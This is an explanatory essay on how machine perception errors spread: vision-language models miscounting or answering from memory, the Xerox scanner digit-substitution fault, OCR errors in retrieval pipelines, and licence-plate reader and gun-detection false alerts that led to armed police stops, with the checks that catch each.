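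They found a similar drop in the more widely used Qwen-VL, Phi-3-Vision and InternVL. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) also traced the loss to the language model's output and found most of the information intact after the encoder and projection. These models are all fairly old, but the coloured-block experiment found a similar gap in a much newer one.

### Answers that come from memory

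When a language model doesn't use the image properly, it still gives an answer, often a familiar one. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked their four models to count overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic logo. Every model was right at least 83% of the time with five circles, as in the real logo, but all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to nearly zero with six. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" in 99.74% of the cases where it miscounted a picture with more than five circles. The models did much worse on five overlapping pentagons, which don't form a famous logo.

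Familiarity can therefore raise scores on ordinary pictures and hide the weakness. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests for it by changing classic visual illusions so that the correct answers also change. Many models kept their original answers, much as models did with the altered riddles in Humanity's First Exam.

A different kind of memory failure arises when a question requires knowledge beyond the picture. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four open models questions such as where a pictured insect is native to. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. For each question, they first checked whether the model recognised the subject, using yes-or-no questions with the correct name and three wrong ones. If the model recognised the subject but answered the original question wrongly, they asked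 that question again with the name included.

In 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, the model answered correctly only once it had the name in writing. It could recognise the insect and state the fact, but it failed to get from the picture to the fact. Similarly, in the Go-board result, the model had both the stones and the numbers available but did not connect them.

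Models failed to recognise the subject in 6% to 26% of cases. The most common failure was a wrong answer even with the subject's name, which happened in about 37% of questions on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings and in 51% to 64% of those on plants and animals. These shares are little guide to miscounts or misread digits, which require hardly any outside knowledge. Vo and colleagues also caution that their categories describe how a model responds to particular tests and don't establish the cause of each error.

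### Remedies and their measured effects

Spacing objects apart can make models much more accurate. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues separated overlapping circles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's counting accuracy rose from 66% to 100%. Adding spaces between letters raised the model's score on the circled-letter task from 88% in the main test to 95%. A warehouse could similarly improve its counts by spreading items out before photographing them.

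Zooming in is less promising when objects touch or overlap, because it doesn't separate them. On most of the shape tasks, the models performed about equally well at all three image sizes. Enlarging a crop should still help when resizing has made a small character illegible. Sometimes shrinking the image helps instead. *SemVink* (2025) found that models could identify content hidden in an optical illusion only after the researchers shrank the image. At full size, hundreds of consecutive vectors carried repetitive background detail that obscured the hidden shape.

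Another approach is to mark the relevant part of the image while the model is answering. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image it draws on, to find and highlight the regions containing the evidence. This improved accuracy in four model families without further training.

Better prompts help much less. Fu and colleagues went beyond rewording and used 1,000 examples to optimise a few extra vectors placed before the question, but accuracy improved only slightly, and adding more vectors brought little further gain. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step didn't improve results on the circles and lines. With more reasoning, the open models' average on the coloured blocks rose only from 0.7% to 1.0%.

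Targeted training produced the largest gain on the blocks, from 3.0% to 68.6%, but the new skill was narrow. When the researchers showed the trained model the images and asked which colours were most common, it was right only 35.0% of the time, even though the answer follows directly from the counts it had learned to give. When they gave it its own counts as text, it was right 74.2% of the time. A pipeline that needs several facts about a picture may therefore work better if the model first writes down the basic counts and then works out the rest from them. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision Language Models* (Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on one visual task can change performance on others in unpredictable ways.

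Vo and colleagues tried matching the remedy to the type of error, using probes trained to predict which type was likely before the model answered. GPT-5 then repaired the image, named the subject, rewrote the question or supplied a relevant fact, and the original model tried again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, for example from 31.0% to 63.9% for Gemma 3 on the celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. In most settings, the largest part of the gain came from cases where GPT-5 supplied facts, so the improvement reflects help from a stronger model as well as accurate prediction of errors.

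One of these probes distinguished very well between failures caused by a degraded image and failures on a clear image of an unfamiliar subject. A pipeline could use such a signal to decide when to request a new photograph. However, the researchers had created the degraded images themselves with blur, noise and compression, so the probe may have learned only to detect that damage, which an ordinary image-quality check could also do.

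The Go-board experiment suggests splitting counting between one program that finds the objects and another that adds them up. The probe worked this way, and with the Qwen3-VL encoder it came within 0.1 stones of the true count on average. The language model using the same encoder was almost always wrong at 15 stones. A designer could do the same as the probe with an object detector and a line of code. The addition would be exact, but the detector could still miss a box hidden behind another. Pang and colleagues note that specialised counting networks are highly accurate but work only for particular categories, such as people or cars. That limitation matters little for a warehouse that counts the same boxes every day.

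## Scanned documents: a misread digit that looks correct

Scanned documents are often harder to check than a model's count of boxes on a shelf, because people file or discard the paper and work from the copy. In 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that common Xerox office scanners were changing digits in copies that looked clear.

### The Xerox scanner fault

*Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, by Kriesel, recounts how a building plan exposed the fault. On the scanned copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. Computerworld reported that in some cases all the rooms were labelled with the same area. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out because the figures should have been in ascending order. Kriesel published the table as an example, and readers then pointed out that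 a 60 in it had also become an 80.

The cause was the way the scanners compressed images. A page of text contains the same shapes many times, so storing every letter and digit separately wastes space. The scanners' software cut each page into small pieces, grouped the pieces that looked alike and stored one image for each group. It then used that image wherever a piece from that group had appeared. When the software wrongly grouped a small 6 with the 8s, the scan showed an 8 copied from elsewhere on the page.

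The scanner software used pattern matching without a learned model. It compared shapes without identifying characters, and Kriesel had switched text recognition off. JBIG2, the scanners' image format, also allows a lossless method that stores the small differences between each piece and the shared image, so software can restore the original exactly. Kriesel inferred that Xerox had left out this correction.

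The error was hard to notice because the wrong digit was a sharp image of a real digit, in the right typeface and position. Ordinary compression damage, such as blurring, makes people suspect that something may be wrong. Text recognition software couldn't have caught the error, because it would have correctly read the 8 as an 8. Scanning the page again and comparing the results could have revealed the problem on the WorkCentre 7556, which produced different numbers in each of three runs, but not on the WorkCentre 7535, which made the same errors every time.

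The fault affected scans saved as digital files, but not ordinary copying, printing or traditional fax. Xerox (2013) linked it to "stress documents", such as pages with small or hard-to-read text and pages that had been scanned several times. Kriesel countered that the scanners also changed small but perfectly readable characters. The bug was eight years old by then, and reseller data suggested that hundreds of thousands of affected machines were in use.

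Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July 2013. The support staff he dealt with had never heard of it but reproduced it. After he published his findings a week later, Tse, a principal engineer at Xerox, pointed out that the settings page already had a warning about "character substitution errors" beside the "normal" quality option, which, despite its name, used the strongest compression. Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, then assured customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they would not see the problem with the factory settings, which used the "higher" option.

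Kriesel soon found altered numbers at the "higher" setting too. On 11 August, Dastin acknowledged that a software bug allowed substitutions even at the default and highest settings. The first patches, which turned pattern matching off, followed on 22 August. Xerox had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many machines received the patch, and no patch could restore the original digits in existing scans. In March 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned this kind of compression for legally significant scans at federal agencies, as Johnson reported in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* (2015).

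### One wrong digit in a question-answering system

A scanned document may now enter a longer pipeline, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from a collection of documents. Suppose the instruction in a pump manual is to replace a filter every 650 hours, and the first stage misreads the number as 850.

That first stage, optical character recognition (OCR), turns the page image into text. The second stage splits the text into passages short enough to search. This may separate the 850 from a maintenance table elsewhere in the manual that still has the correct figure.

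The third stage is retrieval. When a mechanic asks how often to replace the filter, the software looks for passages with similar words or a similar meaning. The words "replace", "filter" and "hours" are all intact, so it finds the right passage as easily as it would if the number were correct. In the last stage, a language model reads the passage and answers "every 850 hours". It may cite the passage accurately, but a mechanic who follows the citation to the stored text will also find 850 there, because only the page image shows the correct figure of 650.

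A misread digit can also make a search fail if it is in something the mechanic searches for, such as the pump's model number. If P-650 is stored as P-850, a search for P-650 may miss the passage and return instructions for another pump. The language model might then give the wrong pump's interval or reply that it can't find the answer. In either case, the error stays in the stored text and can affect everyone who asks about that pump.

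### How much recognition errors cost

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured these losses with a benchmark called OHRBench. It contains 1,261 PDFs, totalling 8,561 pages, drawn from textbooks, law, finance, newspapers, manuals, academic papers and administration. Annotators corrected a machine transcription of every page to produce a reference text. GPT-4o then wrote questions from that text, and the researchers kept 8,498 after automatic filtering and manual review. About 35% of the answers are numbers.

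The researchers ran the same pipeline on the reference text and on the output of several document readers, which are programs that turn page images into text. They averaged the results across two search methods and two small language models. The best reader was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model.

| Measure | Reference text | Best reader | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence present in the retrieved passages | 70.0 | 59.2 | 15% |
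| Answers when given the correct page | 43.9 | 37.5 | 15% |
| Answers from the full pipeline | 36.1 | 31.1 | 14% |

The answer scores measure how closely the wording matches the reference answer. If the losses in retrieval and answering were independent, they would compound to about 28%, but the full pipeline lost only half as much. One likely reason is that the two measures partly count the same errors. The retrieval score drops both when the search misses a passage and when it finds the right passage but some of the text is wrong.

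The full pipeline scored only 36.1 even with perfect text, and its components are now old, so the 14% figure is weak evidence about current systems. But a better language model doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with a model trained to cope with imperfect passages, scores rose overall, but the gap between the reference text and the best reader in that comparison grew from 2.4 to 4.0 points. The stronger model made better use of correct text, so recognition errors lowered its score more.

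To find out which errors matter most, the researchers separated two kinds of recognition noise. Semantic noise changes the content, as when a reader misreads a word or number. They produced it by adding blur, shadows, creases and other damage to page images and running three readers on them. Formatting noise adds stray line breaks, bold markers or inconsistent table code without changing the content. They inserted it directly into the reference text.

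Semantic noise did far more harm. At the severe level, it affected the evidence for more than 60% of the questions, and performance fell by nearly half for most of the search methods and language models. Formatting noise mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts, where the largest losses were 12.7% in retrieval and 9.1% in answering. The larger language model was also less affected by formatting noise than the small ones. It can often infer the structure of a badly formatted table, but it can't recover a digit that is no longer in the text.

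A reader's average accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. The reader Marker produced text that differed more from the reference than MinerU's, but it scored higher on retrieval, at 56.6 compared with 50.1. An average counts a stray formatting command and a wrong digit as similar errors, although only the wrong digit changes the answer. Even single-character errors can reduce accuracy, according to research cited in *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025).

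Skipping text recognition didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested a system that searches page images and gives them directly to a vision-language model. It scored 40.2, almost the same as the 40.6 for the best reader in that comparison, compared with 46.8 for the reference text. The model still has to read the page, so it can misread a digit itself.

### Readers that correct the text

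Traditional text recognition software makes most of its errors by confusing similar shapes, and the result is often obvious nonsense. A vision-language model also draws on what it has learned about language. This helps it read faint print, but it can also lead the model to replace what is on the page with something more likely.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested this with 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page, for example by scrambling the letters inside a word, and then rendered the page as a clean, legible image. A system that reads faithfully should copy "prbolem" exactly, while one that relies too much on language will output "problem". The table gives results for six of the 15 systems on English pages with scrambled words.

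| Reader | Type | Scrambled words read wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General vision-language model | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General vision-language model | 3.4% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General vision-language model | 3.0% | 27% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Vision-language model specialised for documents | 4.8% | 59% |
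| InternVL3.5-4B | General vision-language model | 10.4% | 46% |

The figures in the last column are shares of the errors, although Lee and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of all the scrambled words. Reading them that way exaggerates how often the models restored words. olmOCR restored roughly 3% of all the scrambled words and InternVL3.5 about 5%. Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so a vision-language model can transcribe faithfully.

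The alterations also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of words on the original pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages that contained scrambled ones.

To examine the cause, the researchers highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. In most of the layers they examined, the model directed more attention to the word when its letters were scrambled, so the scrambling had some effect inside the model. But the model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, and none with eight or more. For nearly all the restored words, scrambling had barely changed the model's internal representation. As with the stones on the Go board, the model appeared to have information from the image that it didn't use in its answer.

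Telling the model not to correct anything helped only partly. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction cut the extra errors caused by scrambling from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points, but raised the error rate on unaltered pages from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a collection with few misspellings, it may therefore add more errors than it prevents.

The study didn't measure how often models change digits, because the researchers left numbers unaltered. Context also helps less with numbers. Only one common word fits "prbolem", but both 650 and 850 could be sensible intervals for changing a filter.

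*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), by Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, found a similar problem with names. They tested 17 readers on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten reports preserved on microfilm. On the median page, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had a character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional reader. But Qwen's average error rate was higher, at 11.2% compared with 10.2% for docTR, because Qwen did very badly on a few pages.

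Gardella and colleagues found that some vision-language models added people to lists of names, even where the text was clear. Others replaced a person or country with a different one, usually in legible parts of the page. In an area with no readable text, most of the models they compared wrote plausible words despite instructions to mark unreadable text. Changing six letters of a name on a page of 2,000 characters adds only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate, but it could put the wrong person in a human rights investigation. The researchers give examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how common these errors are.

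### Which checks catch which errors

In *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*, Kriesel noted that a higher quality setting made some characters unreadable, but users could then see the problem and rescan the page. In an automated pipeline, format rules and spelling checks can flag garbled text, such as 650 misread as 6S0, but they will miss 650 misread as 850, an invented name or a silently corrected misspelling.

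These checks should come before any language model processes the text. A model that receives "6S0 hours" may write 650 or another plausible number in its answer, which removes the visible sign of an error.

Comparing two readers can catch fluent errors too, unless both make the same one. In the Uruguayan archive, different vision-language models invented different words for the same unreadable area, but two models that both correct "prbolem" will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error. In that case, it is better to pair a vision-language model with a traditional reader, since neither of the two traditional readers that Lee and colleagues tested ever restored a scrambled word. Gardella and colleagues also suggest combining different kinds of reader, though they haven't yet tested the idea.

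On poor scans, this would produce many disagreements. docTR's median word error rate on the Uruguayan pages was 25%, so a person would have to check about one word in four. Comparing only names, dates and amounts would be more manageable.

Catching an error in a faulty Xerox scan requires the paper original or another piece of information that should agree with the number. A second reader of the scan doesn't help, because both readers will correctly report the false 8. The wrong areas on the building plan were noticeable because they didn't match the size of the rooms, and the 85 in the cost table was noticeable because it was out of order. In an invoice pipeline, the total and the purchase order can be used to check the digits in the same way.

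## Licence plate readers: one misread character and an armed stop

Police in several American towns have pointed guns at drivers because a camera misread a character on a licence plate. Officers can check a camera's reading against the plate on the car, but in these cases they did so only afterwards.

### From photograph to traffic stop

A licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles, and its software converts each plate into a string of characters. A second program compares the string with a "hot list" of plates that police want to find. Many entries come from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database the FBI runs for police forces across the United States, and local forces add their own lists. When the program finds a match, it alerts dispatchers or nearby patrol cars. An officer should then check the alert before stopping the car.

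Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, has roughly 120,000 cameras, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. They read about 20 billion plates a month. The company has given accuracy figures ranging from 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

The software can withhold an alert when its confidence in a character is low. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, gave the example of a plate on which the software is 99% confident of every character except one, and 80% confident of that one. It saves the image but sends no alert. Langley declined to give the exact threshold, but a misread that scores above it can still trigger an alert.

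The officer has to check whether the plate on the car matches the plate on the list, and whether the list entry is correct and up to date. Looking at the car is enough for the first check, but the second usually requires a call to the police force that made the entry.

### Toledo and Sherwood

On 11 April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, photographed Brandon Upchurch's red Dodge pickup and misread a 7 on its plate as a 2, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The misread number matched the plate of a stolen Chevrolet Malibu. A police dog handler found and stopped the pickup.

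The alert already contained a sign of the error. It paired a picture of a Dodge Ram with a plate number registered to a Malibu, according to Toledo Police Department's *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024* (2024). But thieves also move stolen plates onto other vehicles, so an officer could take the wrong make and colour as further evidence of a crime. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) reports that in two months of 2025, Los Angeles police found 24 stolen plates on vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. Only comparing the characters on the plate with those in the alert would have shown whether the system had misread the plate or the plate was stolen.

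Toledo's rules require officers to make that comparison. Upchurch's lawsuit, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *'Get the… Off Me!'* (2025), alleges that the officer didn't. He took cover behind his car door, pointed his gun at Upchurch and ordered him to throw out his keys. He then radioed for backup and read out the pickup's real plate number. According to the lawsuit, the dispatcher confirmed that the pickup wasn't stolen, but the officer continued because Upchurch's behaviour made him suspect "something more to the situation".

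When other officers arrived, the officer told them that Upchurch was not complying but didn't mention that the plates were different. They aimed their weapons at the pickup while he fetched his dog, which then bit Upchurch. The police briefing describes Upchurch as "not fully compliant", but Atlanta Black Star reports that Upchurch was about to kneel when the officer released the dog.

Upchurch spent several hours in jail. Police charged him with obstruction and resisting arrest, and later with failing to comply with an order, but all three charges were dismissed. Atlanta Black Star's *'What Is All You Doing, Man?'* reports that the officer received a verbal reprimand for failing to verify the plate, and that an internal investigation cleared the police over the use of the dog. Upchurch later settled for $35,000, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

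According to the lawsuit, the correct information reached the officer before he released the dog, but by then he had a new reason for the stop. The officers who arrived as backup had even less chance to correct the mistake, because they heard about the suspect but not the mismatch. If a correction reaches only some of the people responding to an alarm, the response may continue, as happened with the cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School, described in the next section.

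On 11 February 2026 in Sherwood, Arkansas, a Flock camera misread the plate on a family's SUV, APX 55X, as APX 55Y, which belonged to a stolen vehicle. The check came minutes too late to prevent an armed stop. Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate* reports that one officer ordered the driver out at gunpoint and handcuffed him, and a second did the same to his partner. Their six-week-old baby was in the back.

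A dispatcher then radioed that the plate had no reports against it in the NCIC. The first officer asked, "Are you sure?" He looked again at the back of the SUV, where the plate had shown all the information he needed from the start. He explained the mix-up to the driver and released the couple.

It is unclear why the officers missed the difference, but X and Y are easy to confuse at a glance, especially for someone who expects to see a Y. A person who looks only quickly can therefore make the same mistake as the camera. A one-letter difference is much harder to miss when an officer reads the plate aloud, character by character, to a dispatcher who has the listed number on a screen.

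### Roseville's check before a stop

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 Flock camera alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to felonies. The department reports that 1,011 of these, or 71%, were misreads and the other 416 were correct matches. Apparently, none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

Under the department's procedure, a dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate, then calls the force that made the entry to ask whether it still wants the vehicle. If officers find the car, they must compare its plate with the listed one and read the number back to the dispatcher. They may stop the car only after the department has confirmed that a criminal case is still active.

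If each misread were an independent test of this procedure, no failures in 1,011 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because many alerts would have come to nothing anyway, as the car had gone before an officer could reach it, and because some misreads were repeats. The cameras kept confusing an 8 and a 9 on one resident's plate, and officers learned to ignore the alerts. Jalopnik asks what would happen if someone really stole that car.

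Business Insider's *Flock misread license plates in 71% of the alerts* brought the Roseville figures to wider attention. Flock replied that Roseville's installation was unusual. The city wanted the cameras to photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing faces, and Flock said the cameras were older models placed higher and farther from traffic than it usually recommends. Police supervisors complained in emails of "blatant misreads" and of plates the cameras had missed, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong*.

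Flock's explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason not to treat 71% as typical of other cities. It is less convincing as a defence of the product because, as Jalopnik notes, Flock installs and maintains its own cameras, so it could have replaced or moved them. A distant camera should also lower the software's confidence scores, and a strict enough threshold would have held back more of the bad alerts.

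State law in Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington requires police to verify an alert before a traffic stop, according to Jalopnik. California has no such law, so Roseville's procedure is the department's own choice. A rule alone may not be enough, since Toledo had one too. Roseville's rule is stronger because it involves a second person and ends the process before officers approach the driver if there is a mismatch.

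### How a tiny error rate produces mostly false alerts

The 71% figure is a share of alerts, not the rate at which the cameras misread plates. The calculation leaves out cars that produced no alert, which were nearly all the cars that passed the cameras.

The department's figures don't include the total number of plates read, so suppose it was 50 million over the two years. Flock's national figures work out at about 167,000 reads per camera per month, so a dozen average cameras would produce roughly that many. Then:

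False alerts per read = 1,011 / 50,000,000 ≈ 0.002%, or one in 49,000

Correct alerts per read = 416 / 50,000,000 ≈ 0.0008%, or one in 120,000

False share of alerts = 1,011 / (1,011 + 416) ≈ 71%

On these assumptions, 99.998% of reads caused no false alert. Most alerts were still wrong because wanted cars were even rarer than misreads that matched the list. If the cameras had read 100 million plates, both rates per read would be half as high, but 71% of alerts would still be false.

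Most misreads are harmless because the wrong string isn't on any list. If the software misread 1% of the 50 million plates, as Flock's more favourable accuracy figure suggests, it would have made 500,000 errors. Only about one in 500 of those would have become a false alert, while the rest would have matched nothing or fallen below the confidence threshold.

Moderately better recognition would still have left most of Roseville's alerts false. Halving the false alerts would have reduced their share from 71% to 55%. Flock would have had to cut them by a factor of about 22, from 1,011 to 46, to bring the share down to 10%. If ten times as many wanted cars had driven past, with the same number of misreads, the false share would have been about 20%.

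Langley argues that people should judge the system by its false alerts, not its misreads, and he is right. But he also says that officers question fewer than one alert in a million. At that rate, it would take more than a billion alerts to produce Roseville's 1,011 misreads. Flock may have improved its software since 2024, and officers may ignore bad alerts without reporting them, so the two figures could measure different things. Even so, his figure is poor evidence of how often alerts are wrong.

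The more alerts police receive, the less carefully they can check each one. Roseville had about two a day. In Oakland, California, the cameras produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, including more than 620,000 for stolen vehicles or plates, or about 1,700 a day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Police reportedly left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they couldn't keep up. Many alerts were probably repeats for the same car, and merging those would reduce the work without making the checks less strict.

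### Correct readings of outdated lists

Even a perfect plate reader would have sent some of the alerts that led police to innocent drivers. The inspector general who oversees the Los Angeles police examined alerts from August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read 210.5 million plates. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the list, but further investigation showed that the car wasn't stolen.

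That is about one case per 1.3 million reads. The true rate was probably higher, because the 161 cases came only from cameras inside patrol cars, while the 210.5 million reads also came from cameras on roofs, poles and trailers. But police recovered only 337 stolen vehicles through the same in-car alerts, so there was roughly one mistaken case for every two recoveries.

Both figures are approximate. The software recorded only one outcome per alert, and several patrol cars often recorded different outcomes for the same incident. The audit didn't count misreads, so it can't show whether Los Angeles had a problem similar to Roseville's.

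404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* states that police stopped all 161 cars. The audit supports only the claim that officers confirmed the matches and later found that the cars weren't stolen. Still, a stop after such an alert can be dangerous because officers often call for backup and a helicopter and order the occupants out of the car. They used these high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests.

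In its response to the audit, which 404 Media quotes, the police department said these errors generally arise when another force or the owner is slow to clear a plate after the car is found. Los Angeles uses three hot lists with different rules for removing entries. Entries in the state's list stay until the force that made them removes them. Entries that city police add by hand expire after three days, and those from the county sheriff do not expire automatically.

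Los Angeles let its contract with Flock expire after the audit, though Flock called the decision a pause (Biometric Update, *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*). The decision won't prevent cases like the 161, because a different company, Axon, supplied the in-car cameras and the fault was in the lists.

An outdated entry also led to an armed stop in Brookfield, Wisconsin, on 6 August 2026. A camera correctly read a woman's plate, which Milwaukee police had listed in connection with a homicide. They no longer wanted the car, but a staff member had failed to delete the entry. Brookfield officers stopped her with guns drawn and learned this only when they called Milwaukee afterwards. She told a local television station that the same thing had happened earlier that week. Under Roseville's procedure, officers make this call before the stop, which would have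 caught the error here.

### An incomplete plate in Minnesota

A bad list entry and a failed check led to the stop of Joel Feder, a motoring journalist. In June 2026, he was in Plymouth, Minnesota, testing a Range Rover that had the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. New Jersey uses this unusual format for manufacturers' plates, with the middle two digits in smaller type.

Another of the company's cars had lost its plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The national database listed the plate as 34 DTM, without the small digits, so any car whose plate began with 34 and ended with DTM could trigger an alert. Plymouth police received alerts about Feder's car on 26 and 28 June. The second time, they waited outside a shop until he and his wife returned, then boxed the Range Rover in with four police cars. The officers kept their hands on their holsters but did not draw their guns, according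 to FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*.

The first reports said the camera had missed the small digits, but Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes Flock's spokesman, Joshua Thomas, as saying that the software was supposed to find 34 DTM and did so. It would have flagged the car even if the 10 had been full size, because police sometimes have only part of a plate and want alerts for partial matches. If so, the system worked as designed, but the design makes false alerts more likely. A label on the alert showing that the camera had detected extra characters could have helped the officers.

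An officer checked the database before the stop. Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) records that he searched for 34DTM and found a manufacturer's plate that its owner had reported lost. But he had searched for the characters in the alert, not the full number on the car, so the database returned the same incomplete entry. The match did not confirm the alert, just as a second reader of a faulty Xerox scan cannot confirm that the scan is accurate.

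The department told FOX 9 that an officer who checked the plate by hand would have received the same information. That is true if the officer searched for 34DTM. Comparing the entry with the photograph was a better check, since Feder could read the 10 clearly when an officer showed him the image, but someone would still have had to know, or ask, whether the small digits were part of the number. When officers rarely see a plate format, they have good reason to call the registered owner before planning a stop. A phone call to Jaguar Land Rover, which owned the car, eventually cleared up the confusion.

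The error had already affected other cars. Feder's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* reports an officer's statement that cameras were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. In Nebraska, police held another motoring journalist for 90 minutes over the same entry. Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) adds that the police database couldn't verify his car's identification number either.

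### Correcting the source

Once Plymouth police understood the mistake, they couldn't correct it for other forces, because Flock lets a police force suppress a bad alert only for itself. An officer therefore warned Feder that he could be stopped again in the next town and told him to leave the car at home.

Only the force that made the entry could change it, and accounts differ on which force that was. According to the incident report, it was the Los Angeles Police Department, and the officer told Jaguar Land Rover to contact the department. Feder later named a county sheriff's station. If he was right, the company's first call would have gone to the wrong force.

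Langley proposes that any force should be able to challenge an entry in the national database. The force that made the entry would then have perhaps a day or a week to defend it, and if it didn't, the database would delete the entry automatically. An error found in one town could then be corrected for drivers elsewhere. But a mistaken challenge or a slow reply could delete the entry for a car that really was stolen.

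He also suggests that entries should expire after a week or a month unless investigators renew them, as Flock already requires for local lists. That would help when owners recover their cars but police forget to clear the entries. It would not have helped Feder, because police stopped him four days after the entry appeared. Catching a mistake made during entry requires a check at that point, such as a rule that rejects a New Jersey manufacturer's plate without its two small digits.

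### Known cases and missing rates

The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that represents residents in lawsuits against plate-reader networks, searched media reports and court records for cases like these. By July 2026, it had found at least 27 since 2018. Machine errors accounted for about a third, and the rest involved human mistakes, such as entering the wrong plate or misinterpreting an alert. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before discovering the error.

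The group's online list has since grown to 37 entries, but it includes only known cases and can't show how often such stops happen. Many drivers never contact a reporter or a lawyer, so the true number is probably much higher. Stops at gunpoint are also more likely to make the news than stops that end in a polite apology, so the list may overstate their share. The entries are not all comparable. The list counts Roseville's 1,427 alerts as one incident, although the city reports no wrongful stops, and it describes Feder's case as a misread.

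Calculating an error rate requires a count of all the stops that followed an alert, including the uneventful ones. Oak Park, Illinois, was the only place the Institute found that regularly published such figures. In a typical reporting period, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the stops prompted by a Flock alert. Oak Park is one small community and ended its contract in August 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about the country as a whole. The Los Angeles inspector general has recommended that the city's police keep a standard record of every stop that begins with an alert, which would allow the same calculation for a much larger force.

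## The Kenwood High School gun alert: a cancelled alarm that still brought police

In most of the plate-reader stops, officers skipped a check or made it too late. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, staff checked a false gun alert within two minutes and cancelled it. Armed police still arrived seventeen minutes later and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos.

### The evening of 20 October 2025

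Baltimore County's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to search security camera images for guns. When the software detects a likely gun, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025). The district's update also gives a timeline of the Kenwood incident.

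Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with friends after football practice. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued an alert about something in his hand. The software gave a 90% probability that it was a gun, according to a lawsuit Allen and three friends later filed. Omnilert spokesperson Blake Mitchell told The Baltimore Banner that the company's reviewers verified the image and forwarded it within seconds because it closely resembled a gun.

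Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police sergeant reviewed the alert. They saw no gun and cancelled it.

At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

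Allen counted about eight police cars. Officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed and searched him, and the lawsuit alleges that they did the same to his three friends. They found no weapon. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage in which several officers gathered around the picture only after the search and concluded that it looked more like a bag.

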